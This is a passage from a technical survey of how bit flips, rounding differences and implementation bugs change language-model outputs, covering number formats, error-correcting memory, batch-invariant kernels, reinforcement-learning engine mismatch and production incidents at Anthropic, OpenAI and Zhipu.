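Huang and colleagues also ranked number formats by how well models recovered from a flip. Integers came first, followed by fp16, fp32 and bf16. The exponents explain this order. A flip can multiply a weight by a much larger factor in fp32 and bf16 than in fp16, and a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in bf16 (1 in 16) as in fp32 (1 in 32).

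*BitFlipScope* (2025), which describes a tool for locating flipped bits, assumes the opposite, that a flip does more harm in an 8-bit model. Both views can be right, because the typical flip is worse in int8 even though the worst flip is far worse in bf16. A random flip in an int8 weight changes it by 32 steps on average, about a quarter of the largest possible value. In bf16, nearly half of all flips hit a fraction bit and change the weight by at most half its size.

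### Rare collapses behind a good average

An average loss of 1.6 points could come from slight harm by every flip or severe harm by a few. Ko and colleagues found that most flips did nothing and a few destroyed the model when they flipped only top exponent bits in Llama-3.2-1B, run in bf16. At an error rate that produced about 1.5 flips per trial, accuracy on four-option science questions fell to near chance in 10 of 100 trials. At a tenth of that rate, it did so in one of 100. Both results imply that roughly 7 percent of these flips caused such a drop. Over 99 percent of the values that could be flipped were intermediate results, so the share for weights alone may be different.

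Liu and Chen flipped bits only in the weights, which were stored in int8. Each bit in the weight matrices of OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights, had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, which gave about 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed near its normal value in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

They then searched the failed trials and found single bit flips that could cause the collapse on their own. Every flip they traced was in a weight that multiplies the same input, channel 706. As with super weights, a large input magnifies any error in the weight. Channel 706 reached about 6, while most others stayed within 0.2 of zero, so the same flip did at least 30 times as much damage there.

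The results for OPT-125M have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, extreme results dominate the average. The worst trial alone adds nearly 13 points to the average perplexity over all 500 trials, but it would barely change the median. Neither the average nor the median shows how often the model fails, so a robustness test should also report the failure rate and the worst results.

A small test can easily miss the tail. If a fraction p of trials fail, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a test with 100 trials shows no failure about 90 percent of the time, and even a test with 1,000 trials shows none 37 percent of the time. Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four more models, at the same error rate:

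| Model | Bits flipped per trial | Trials above perplexity 100 | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times as often as Llama-2-7B, although the two models are about the same size, so a result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

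Llama-2-7B in int8 usually kept working with 15 million flipped bits. When Ko and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B in bf16 at an error rate of one in a billion, performance fell to chance in every trial. That rate flips only about 130 bits in the weights, eight of them top exponent bits. The error rate in the int8 model was 300,000 times as high, though the tests are not directly comparable because Ko and colleagues also flipped bits in intermediate results. The int8 model probably tolerated more errors mainly because int8 has a limited range.

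### Random and chosen flips

Random sign flips do little harm. When Ko and colleagues flipped only sign bits in Llama-3.2-1B, they found no significant effect until the error rate reached 1 in 100,000, or about 1.6 million flips across weights and intermediate results. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found that many image classifiers showed no consistent loss of accuracy after as many as 100,000 random sign flips.

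Flipping the sign bits of two deliberately chosen weights, in two different experts, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78 percent to zero. At 16 bits per weight, a model of this size has about 480 billion bits, so a random flip has about a 1 in 240 billion chance of hitting either of those two. The result shows how much damage is possible, but it doesn't measure how much an accidental flip is likely to do.

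*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that a few deliberately chosen flips can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. The random-flip tests described here measured accuracy and perplexity, so they don't show how often an accidental flip would weaken refusal in a model that otherwise still works.

### Fault rates and error-correcting memory

Raw error rates vary widely between types of memory. Ko and colleagues cite a ByteDance survey of 100,000 servers, which found 0.07 errors per device per month in ordinary server memory. A Huawei survey of 15,000 AI accelerators found 35 per device per month in HBM2, an older generation of the stacked memory used in AI chips. This 500-fold difference is only a rough guide, because the workloads differed and one permanent fault can cause the same error repeatedly.

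Most of these errors never reach a model in a data centre, because GPU memory usually has an error-correcting code. The hardware adds 16 check bits to every 256 bits of data, which increases storage by 6.25 percent. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The comparison has 65,536 possible results, enough for each of the 272 possible single-bit errors to have its own, so the result identifies which bit to flip back.

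In the usual version of the code, any two-bit error produces a pattern outside those 272, so the hardware detects it but cannot repair it. The hardware also detects about 99.6 percent of larger errors. The other 0.4 percent produce one of the 272 patterns, so the hardware flips the wrong bit and passes on corrupted data without a warning.

Errors that the code cannot correct are rare. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 848 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Over 855 days, the system logged 32 double-bit errors, or one for every 62 years of running a single GPU. The errors affected only six GPUs, and most occurred while the operators were still testing the system. In 70.6 percent of cases, the hardware kept the GPU running by switching to a spare row of memory or stopping the program that was using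 the faulty row.

Such errors are still common in large systems. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times. That is one interruption every 18 hours, but only one for every 34 years of GPU operation.

An interruption is expensive, but it does not silently change a model's answers. Silent corruption can still occur when the error-correcting code miscorrects a multi-bit error as a single-bit one, or when an error occurs in hardware that the code does not cover. Huang and colleagues note that some GPUs and some of the storage inside the chips lack full protection.

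### Limiting, detecting and repairing the damage

Liu and Chen propose a way to make flips less harmful without detecting them. Their software rotates each layer's weights before quantizing the model, then applies the matching rotation to the layer's inputs at run time. The two rotations cancel out, so the layer computes the same result apart from rounding, but each outlier is spread over many channels. An input of 6 spread evenly over OPT-125M's 768 channels would contribute only about 0.2 to each.

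With the rotation, none of the four larger models failed in 1,000 trials, and the highest perplexity for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 32,500 to 8.4. The lack of failures is strong evidence of improvement only for Qwen2.5-7B, because the others failed at most twice without the rotation. QuaRot, an existing rotation method, did equally well against random flips. The new method adds less than 0.6 percent to storage, 5 to 14 percent to the time to process a prompt and up to 10 percent to the time to generate each new token.

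Liu and Chen also tested a defence that checks weights in groups of 512 and removes any group that looks corrupted. It failed in every trial. At this error rate, a group has 1.2 flipped bits on average, so the defence deleted most of the model. The defence might work well against a single flip.

Ko and colleagues suggest using the 16 check bits differently. Their memory controller sorts numbers into ranges and protects only the range of each number. If a flip moves a number into another range, the controller restores the right range and substitutes a typical value from it. With the four ranges in their example, a weight of 1/64 that had become 5 × 10^36 would be replaced with 0.5, which is 32 times too large but no longer huge. The controller ignores flips that leave a number in the same range.

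With this protection, Llama-3.2-1B kept its accuracy up to an error rate of one in a million and lost a little at one in 100,000. However, the method requires new memory controllers. It also no longer repairs single-bit errors exactly, so the design keeps the ordinary code available for data that must be exact.

Software can also detect flips on existing hardware. Tahmasivand and colleagues run the model on a fixed test text after each reply and compare its final output vector with a stored copy. Any difference means something has changed. They ran 500,000 trials on each of ten models, flipping one random bit in each trial. With a test text of 200 tokens, the check caught 91.1 to 99.8 percent of the flips and added 1.0 to 7.7 percent to the running time. With 1,000 tokens, it caught at least 96.8 percent but added up to 28.9 percent. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had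 no meaningful effect on perplexity.

The software repairs corrupted weights by finding the layer, row and column of each one and solving a set of equations to recover its exact original value. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, using data that takes up 1.9 to 5 percent of the model's memory. The repair is more than 100 times as fast as reloading the model, which would help most on a device with a slow or unreliable connection.

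Huang and colleagues propose two checks for faults in the arithmetic. One compares sums computed before and after a matrix multiplication, and the other generates the first token twice. Neither would reveal a corrupted stored weight, because both calculations in each check would use the same wrong value. The check by Tahmasivand and colleagues can reveal one because its reference comes from the undamaged model, but it needs arithmetic that gives identical results every time. Otherwise, an ordinary rounding difference would look like a flipped bit.

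## Rounding differences at run time with unchanged weights

A model can give two different answers to the same prompt even if its weights are unchanged, the hardware works correctly and the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. That order can change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of requests the server is handling.

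### How the order of addition changes a sum

Yuan and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043. In bf16, the next value after 1 is 1.0078, so any result between them is rounded to whichever is nearer, with the midpoint at about 1.0039.

| Order | After the first addition | After the second addition |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078 |
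| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1.0016, which rounds to 1 | 1.0027, which rounds to 1 |

In the first order, the two small numbers together are large enough to affect the result, but in the second, rounding discards them one at a time. Both orders give the same result in fp32, but fp32 makes such differences rarer without eliminating them. For example, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order can change the last bits of the fp32 result.

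*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, explains why the order of addition depends on the batch size. A server usually groups requests from several users into a batch and processes them together. For each operation, the GPU runs a small program called a kernel and divides the work among its cores. A large batch has enough sums for each core to compute whole ones, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. With a small batch, the kernel may also use different GPU instructions, which add numbers in a different order.

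The number of GPUs can also affect rounding. When several GPUs share a model, each can compute part of a sum before they combine the parts, so using four GPUs instead of two changes how the numbers are grouped. The type of GPU can also affect rounding, because different types have different cores and instructions, and the software may choose different kernels for them.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to thread scheduling, which is hard to predict. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It ran the same bf16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. According to its post, the kernels normally used to generate text with a language model always add in the same order for a given batch. But the batch size changes with the load on the server, so a user who repeats a prompt can get a different reply. The dispute doesn't affect the measurements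 by Yuan and colleagues, who changed the hardware and batch size on purpose.

### How one token changes the rest of the reply

A tiny change in the logits matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, as the margin model of decision flips would predict. In one of Yuan's examples, a bf16 run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. Another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead of "know".

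The margin in the first run was 0.125, which is one bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the neighbouring value would have been enough to produce the tie. The two runs then continued from different text. Yuan and colleagues found that such narrow margins are common in reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

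Thinking Machines Lab asked the language model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and replies of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies started to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and most of the 80 versions came from differences at later tokens.

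### Twelve configurations of the same model

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with seven to eight billion weights under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation across these configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. For reply length, this is the average of the per-problem standard deviations. The first two models in the table are reasoning models.

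| Model | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, fp16 | Reply length, bf16 | Reply length, fp16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 5.7 points | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 9,349 tokens | 7,822 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 211 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 points | 119 tokens | 50 tokens |

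In fp32, all these figures were zero. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the configurations gave different text for over 90 percent of problems when the first model ran in bf16, but for only 2.2 percent when it ran in fp32.

The paper's abstract describes its largest figures as "up to 9% variation" in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens. Since they are standard deviations, the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger still. But the spread in accuracy is large mainly because AIME has so few problems, and each one is worth 3.3 points. If a model had a 50 percent chance of solving each problem, independently on each run, the standard deviation would be

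√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 9.1 points

which is almost exactly the largest value in the table. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in bf16 was only 1.0 point. These numbers are what one would expect if a change of configuration redrew many individual answers without making the model better or worse.

Results with random sampling support this. Yuan and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over repeated runs and compared the averages across six configurations. With 16 runs per problem in bf16, the first model's average on AIME had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With 64 runs it was 0.4 points, lower than the 0.7 points in fp32. A configuration that lowered the model's ability would still have had a clearly lower average after 64 runs.

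In a separate test, Qi and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from higher precision. They ran a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model 32 times on each AIME question, with up to 32,000 tokens per reply. It scored 29.9 percent in bf16, 30.9 percent in fp16 and 28.4 percent in fp32.

A single greedy run on a small test can make one model look several points better than another purely because of the hardware. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging over many sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using fp32 when only one greedy run is possible.

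### The cost of identical results

Running a model in fp32 takes about twice as much memory and time as running it in bf16. To reduce memory use, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores weights in bf16 but converts them to fp32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34 percent less memory than full fp32. With LayerCast, under 3.4 percent of replies differed between configurations.

Thinking Machines Lab instead removed the cause of the variation by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms of each sum in the same order regardless of batch size. This makes the result repeatable, though no more accurate. A transformer needs such kernels for three operations: rescaling the residual stream, multiplying matrices and computing attention. The matrix multiplication kernel always divides the work the same way, even when another way would be faster, which makes it about 20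 percent slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

Attention is harder because the sums grow with the text. Suppose the cache holds 1,000 tokens. A conventional kernel dividing the work among four cores gives each core 250 tokens, but it would divide the tokens differently if a different number of cores were available. The batch-invariant kernel always uses pieces of a fixed size, such as 256 tokens, which gives three pieces of 256 and a last piece of 232. The boundaries stay in the same places however many requests the server has.

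With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

Later the same month, developers of SGLang, another program for serving models, reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent with the two faster attention kernels it tested, compared with 62 percent for the Thinking Machines version. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different workloads. In 50 trials per test, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode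 mainly for debugging and reproducing results. That mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, and it needed more work for models spread over more than two GPUs.

### Run-time drift compared with quantization

Blagojevich and Sunderland compared how often run-time differences and rounded weights change a model's decision. They used Clef-flash and Clef, two Cloudflare models with 9 and 27 billion weights. Both models choose one option from a fixed list, such as 77 possible purposes of a bank customer's message. The table shows the share of 2,400 decisions that changed. FP8 and NVFP4 are 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that round the activations as well as the weights.

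| Change | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting llama.cpp, bf16 | 0% | 0% |
| Restarting vLLM, bf16 | 0% | 0.17% |
| Restarting vLLM, FP8 | 0.21% | 0% |
| Restarting vLLM, NVFP4 | 0.83% | 0.92% |
| Different serving software, bf16 | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size 8 instead of 1 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Different kernel for one kind of layer | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| 8-bit quantization, Q8_0 | 0.88% | 1.04% |
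| 8-bit quantization, FP8 | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| 4-bit quantization, Q4_K_M | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| 4-bit quantization, NVFP4 | 5.79% | 5.67% |

FP8 changed more decisions than a restart, and switching software changed fewer than 8-bit quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted otherwise in both cases before analysing the quantization results. But Q8_0 changed barely more decisions than the noisiest restart, so a study that compares an 8-bit build with its original in different software could mistake some of the run-time differences for an effect of quantization. The 4-bit builds changed about four to seven times as many decisions as any run-time source.

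The zero for llama.cpp fits the explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, because in this test the program handled one request at a time, so the batch never changed. The drift in vLLM is harder to explain. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started Clef's NVFP4 build a third time, 4 decisions differed from the second start and 22 from the first. Restarting therefore changed which close decisions flipped, but each start still differed from the original model on 137 to 139 decisions.

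On the full set of 31,275 questions, the run-time drift from moving Clef to different software changed about 0.5 percent of its decisions but had no measurable effect on accuracy, which fell by at most 0.02 points. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed 1,000 decisions, 436 for the worse and 430 for the better, so accuracy again barely changed. NVFP4, a harsher 4-bit format, made 762 decisions worse and 560 better, which lowered accuracy by 0.65 points.

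Quantization mostly changed decisions where the original model was unsure. Clef-flash gave its preferred option a probability below 70 percent on 16 percent of the questions. These questions accounted for all the flips under Q8_0, 98 percent under FP8, 90 percent under Q4_K_M and 86 percent under NVFP4. NVFP4, a 4-bit format, still flipped 11 of the 18,125 decisions in which the original was at least 90 percent confident.

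These are low estimates for a chat model, because a decision model answers in one step, without a long reply in which an early difference can spread. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a test of two kernels for the same 8-bit multiplication. Each kernel reproduced its own output exactly, but no generated text was the same under both. They also cite a comparison of five serving programs in which the choice of program alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, which is too much to fit the pattern of small, cancelling changes. But serving programs can differ in more than the order of their additions, so rounding may not be the only cause.

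### Reinforcement learning with two engines

Rounding differences can affect the weights during reinforcement learning, which could do lasting harm. In this training, the model writes replies, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. For speed, most systems use one program, the sampling engine, to write the replies and another, the training engine, to recompute their probabilities and adjust the weights. The two engines start from the same weights but round differently.

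Call the probability of a reply y under the training engine π(y), its probability under the sampling engine μ(y), and its score R(y). The simplest method should adjust the weights in the direction

average over y drawn from π of R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction of weight change that most increases the probability of y. But the replies come from μ, so the average gives some of them too much weight and others too little. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each reply's contribution by

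π(y) / μ(y) = product over all tokens of (π of the token / μ of the token)

This removes the bias, but the ratio becomes erratic in long replies because every token adds an error. In tests of Qwen3-4B in bf16, *Relax* (2026) found that the two engines' log-probabilities differed by an average of 0.0122 per token. If the errors were independent and had random signs, they would typically add up to about 0.0122 × √8,000 = 1.1 over a reply of 8,000 tokens, which would make the ratio about three times too high or too low. In fp16 the average difference was 0.0016, and the same calculation gives an error of about 15 percent.

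Using the same number format in both engines doesn't remove the mismatch. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that one program may round an intermediate result to bf16 where another keeps it in fp32. Suppose one step produces 1.003 and the next subtracts 1. Rounding to bf16 between the steps turns 1.003 into 1, so the answer is 0, while rounding only at the end gives about 0.003.

Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that bf16 itself is the root cause of the mismatch between engines. Its steps are eight times as large as fp16's, so slightly different results from the two engines are more likely to round to different values. In their measurements, switching both engines to fp16 made the mismatch over whole replies about 24 times smaller.

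They then trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it had initially solved in 20 to 80 percent of attempts. Since the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should have brought its accuracy close to 100 percent. In bf16, accuracy with a common method called GRPO peaked at 73 percent in one training framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. Correcting each token separately only delayed the collapse. Correcting whole replies kept training stable, but it was slow and accuracy peaked at 95 percent. In fp16, accuracy reached 99 percent even with a simple method.

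Another comparison supports rounding as the cause. When Qi and colleagues kept the training engine in bf16 but ran the sampling engine in fp32, training became stable, although sampling took nearly three times as long. They also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. In extreme cases, with the same weights, one engine gave a token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the same explanation by making the two engines produce bit-for-bit identical results, which removed the mismatch. Training then ran smoothly without any correction. With ordinary engines and no correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, at about the same time as the mismatch spiked. Correcting with importance sampling also prevented the collapse. The post shows one run of each kind, so it gives little idea of how often a collapse would occur.

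Later work confirms that fp16 reduces the mismatch, but the results differ on how much that helps training. In *Relax*, the fp16 run began to earn positive rewards after about 15 steps instead of 30, but both runs ended with nearly the same reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B trained better when fp16 was combined with another correction to the precision settings, so the benefit of fp16 alone is unclear.

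*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that training collapsed in fp16 much as it had in bf16, but stayed stable when the learning rate was reduced on a schedule triggered by reply length. The paper concludes that precision alone does not explain the instability. The result shows that fp16 does not always prevent collapse, but rounding could still be a cause, because fp16 reduces the mismatch without eliminating it. Large weight adjustments might amplify even a small mismatch, in which case either finer rounding or a lower learning rate could help, depending on the system.

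Other remedies keep the number format unchanged. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes methods that cap the importance ratio or ignore replies where it is extreme. In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. To prevent this, the training engine can reuse the sampling engine's choices of expert. The fp16 remedy also has drawbacks. Because fp16 has a narrow range, very small gradients become zero unless the software scales them up first. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that values in very large models might also exceed fp16's upper limit.

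Rounding can also keep a small weight adjustment from reaching the sampling engine. In bf16, values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If the trainer keeps its weights in fp32 and adds 0.00001 to one of them, the bf16 copy it passes to the sampling engine will usually be unchanged. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) claims that most adjustments are lost this way. Repeated adjustments in the same direction would eventually change the bf16 copy, as long as the trainer accumulates them in fp32.

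### The case against full determinism

Some researchers don't want identical outputs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model defines a range of possible replies with different probabilities, and that producing a single fixed reply hides this range. A safety test with one greedy reply per prompt can miss a harmful reply that appears once in a hundred samples. Some methods for solving hard problems also depend on variety, because they sample several chains of reasoning and take a vote on the answer. The paper adds that once someone has found an exploit, determinism makes it work every time.

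They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means identical output every time. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different replies stay the same, and semantic stability means that the meaning of the replies stays the same. They consider the last two better goals for most purposes, but accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, software tests and some audits.

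Their objection is much stronger against greedy decoding than against batch-invariant kernels. The deterministic mode that LMSYS describes also works with random sampling. It generates the random numbers from a seed, so a tester can draw a hundred varied replies by changing the seed, and reproduce any of them later with the same prompt and seed. Rounding differences are a poor substitute for seeded sampling, because they depend on the server's load and change the reply only where two tokens are nearly tied. The remaining objection is that deterministic mode takes extra computation. Someone who needs only a stable average may benefit more from using that computation to draw a third more samples.

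## Implementation faults in deployed and training systems

Ordinary rounding differences change a reply only where two tokens are nearly tied, but a programming fault can make the software pick a token to which the model assigns a very low probability. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three faults that made some replies from Claude, the company's language model, worse in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two corrupted the choice of the next token.

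### How Claude lost its most probable token

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chips, including Google's TPUs. After calculating a probability for every token, the software keeps the most probable ones, usually enough to make up 99 or 99.9 percent of the total probability, and draws one of them at random. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU version occasionally discarded the most probable token under greedy decoding, which should always choose that token. They added a workaround and later traced the fault to mixed number formats.

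Claude's code calculated token probabilities in bf16. But part of the TPU works natively in the more precise fp32, so the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to fp32 to save time. Different operations then compared differently rounded versions of the same probabilities. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.4010 and token B has 0.3999. A is ahead in fp32, but neighbouring bf16 values in this range are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.4004 in bf16. The software then has to break the tie by another rule, such as taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary. In Claude, this kind of mismatch sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates.

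On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the post gives both dates), Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the sampling code to fix the mismatch. The engineers also removed the old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but this exposed a second fault. The code used an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the k most probable tokens. By design, it can make mistakes among the least probable tokens, where they should hardly matter. But with certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

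The second fault could do much more harm than a disagreement over a near-tie. If A and B are almost equally probable, losing A matters little because B is nearly as good a choice. But suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 97 percent and another token 1 percent. If "Paris" is missing from the candidates, the software must choose from the remaining 3 percent, and the other token's probability rises from 1 percent to 33 percent. The margin between the two tokens is 4.6, compared with 0.125 in the near-tie that Yuan and colleagues observed. Ordinary rounding could hardly overcome a margin that wide, but this fault can remove the most probable token however wide its margin.

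The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after top-k and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. The engineers never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too. They then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved more of the calculation to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

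InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code. He has a point, because a test can check top-k without a language model by giving it a list of numbers and confirming that it returns the largest. But this fault depended on the surrounding operations, so a test that ran top-k alone might have passed.

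### Thai and Chinese characters in English replies

On 25 August, Anthropic also deployed a wrong configuration to its TPU servers. As a result, a performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. Some users who asked a question in English might have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and some of Claude's code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic doesn't explain which calculation went wrong, so rounding may not have been involved.

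Users began to complain in early August, when only the routing fault was active. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and did not start investigating until late August. By then the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared.

Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A wrong token can derail the rest of a reply, but a capable model can also continue sensibly after the error, which makes faults harder to find with tests that score only the final answer. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters.

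### Incoherent replies from ChatGPT

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, as Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reported. The problem seemed to affect only GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributed the problem to a bug introduced by an optimization. The kernels that run the model produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

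OpenAI said the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", meaning the numbers that stand for tokens. "Slightly" is misleading because a token's number is only its position in the vocabulary, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 can be unrelated. The description may instead be a loose analogy for wrong logits. In either case, the error was far more harmful than ordinary rounding, which can change the wording of a reply but normally leaves it coherent.

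Gibberish is easy to notice. According to the status page, OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after announcing an investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally about seven and a half hours after the announcement. Gizmodo gave a later end time, which would make the incident about 16 and a half hours long.

### Similar faults in other systems

Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had a fault in 2025 that resembled the one behind Claude's foreign characters. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) traces it to a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that limits the model's choice of tokens so that its output follows a required format. The bug led to token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. The investigation also found that Codex performed slightly worse on some older hardware, which OpenAI then retired, and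 that two stray newlines around the description of the model's tools did not affect performance.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI found a fault that appeared only on busy servers. A news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, reports that GLM-5 sometimes produced garbled text, rare characters or repetition during long programming tasks. One part of Zhipu's system reads the prompt and fills the key-value cache, and another writes the reply. The part that writes replies could give a section of the cache to a new request while the other part was still writing data there for an old one, so the model read the wrong data while generating the new reply. This could corrupt the output even when the weights and arithmetic were correct.

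| Fault | How often it struck | What an affected reply looked like | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, approximate top-k | Share not published | Likely tokens replaced by unlikely ones | User reports |
| Claude, wrong configuration | "A small subset of users" | Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors | User reports |
| ChatGPT, faulty kernels | Share not published | Nonsense | User reports |
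| Codex, constrained sampling | Under 0.25% of sessions | A switch to another language | User feedback |
| GLM-5, cache conflict | 3 to 5 in 10,000 requests in a simulation | Garbled or repeated text | User reports |

The GLM-5 figure is uncertain because the same summary also gives a lower rate before the repair, just over 0.001 percent. The lower figure may refer to live traffic and the higher one to a deliberately overloaded test system, but the summary doesn't explain the difference.

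An ordinary benchmark can't detect a fault that ruins only 0.25 percent of replies, because the fault lowers accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, a tester would need about 200,000 independent questions for each version for a drop that small to equal two standard errors. Looking for the symptom itself takes far fewer replies. If 0.25 percent of English replies contain a stray foreign character, a sample of 1,200 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

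Zhipu found a warning sign that takes even less computation to detect. Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses. The text was often garbled when the main model accepted unusually few guesses and repetitive when it accepted nearly all of them. Zhipu's servers now stop a reply if acceptance falls below one limit or rises above another.

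User complaints alone don't show that the arithmetic is at fault. When users reported in March 2026 that Claude had become worse at programming, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) found three causes, all in the software around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and a new instruction limiting the length of replies lowered scores on one test by 3 percent. As in 2025, the company's tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

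### Different hosts for the same open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can run the model and sell access to it. Each host chooses its own hardware, number formats and software, so customers who pick the same model can get different results from different hosts.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began publishing comparisons of hosts in 2025. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* tested tool calls, the structured requests that a model writes to run other programs, and found significant differences between hosts. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026), Moonshot says that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported. It enforced the right settings on its own service, but later tests still found widespread differences between that service and other hosts.

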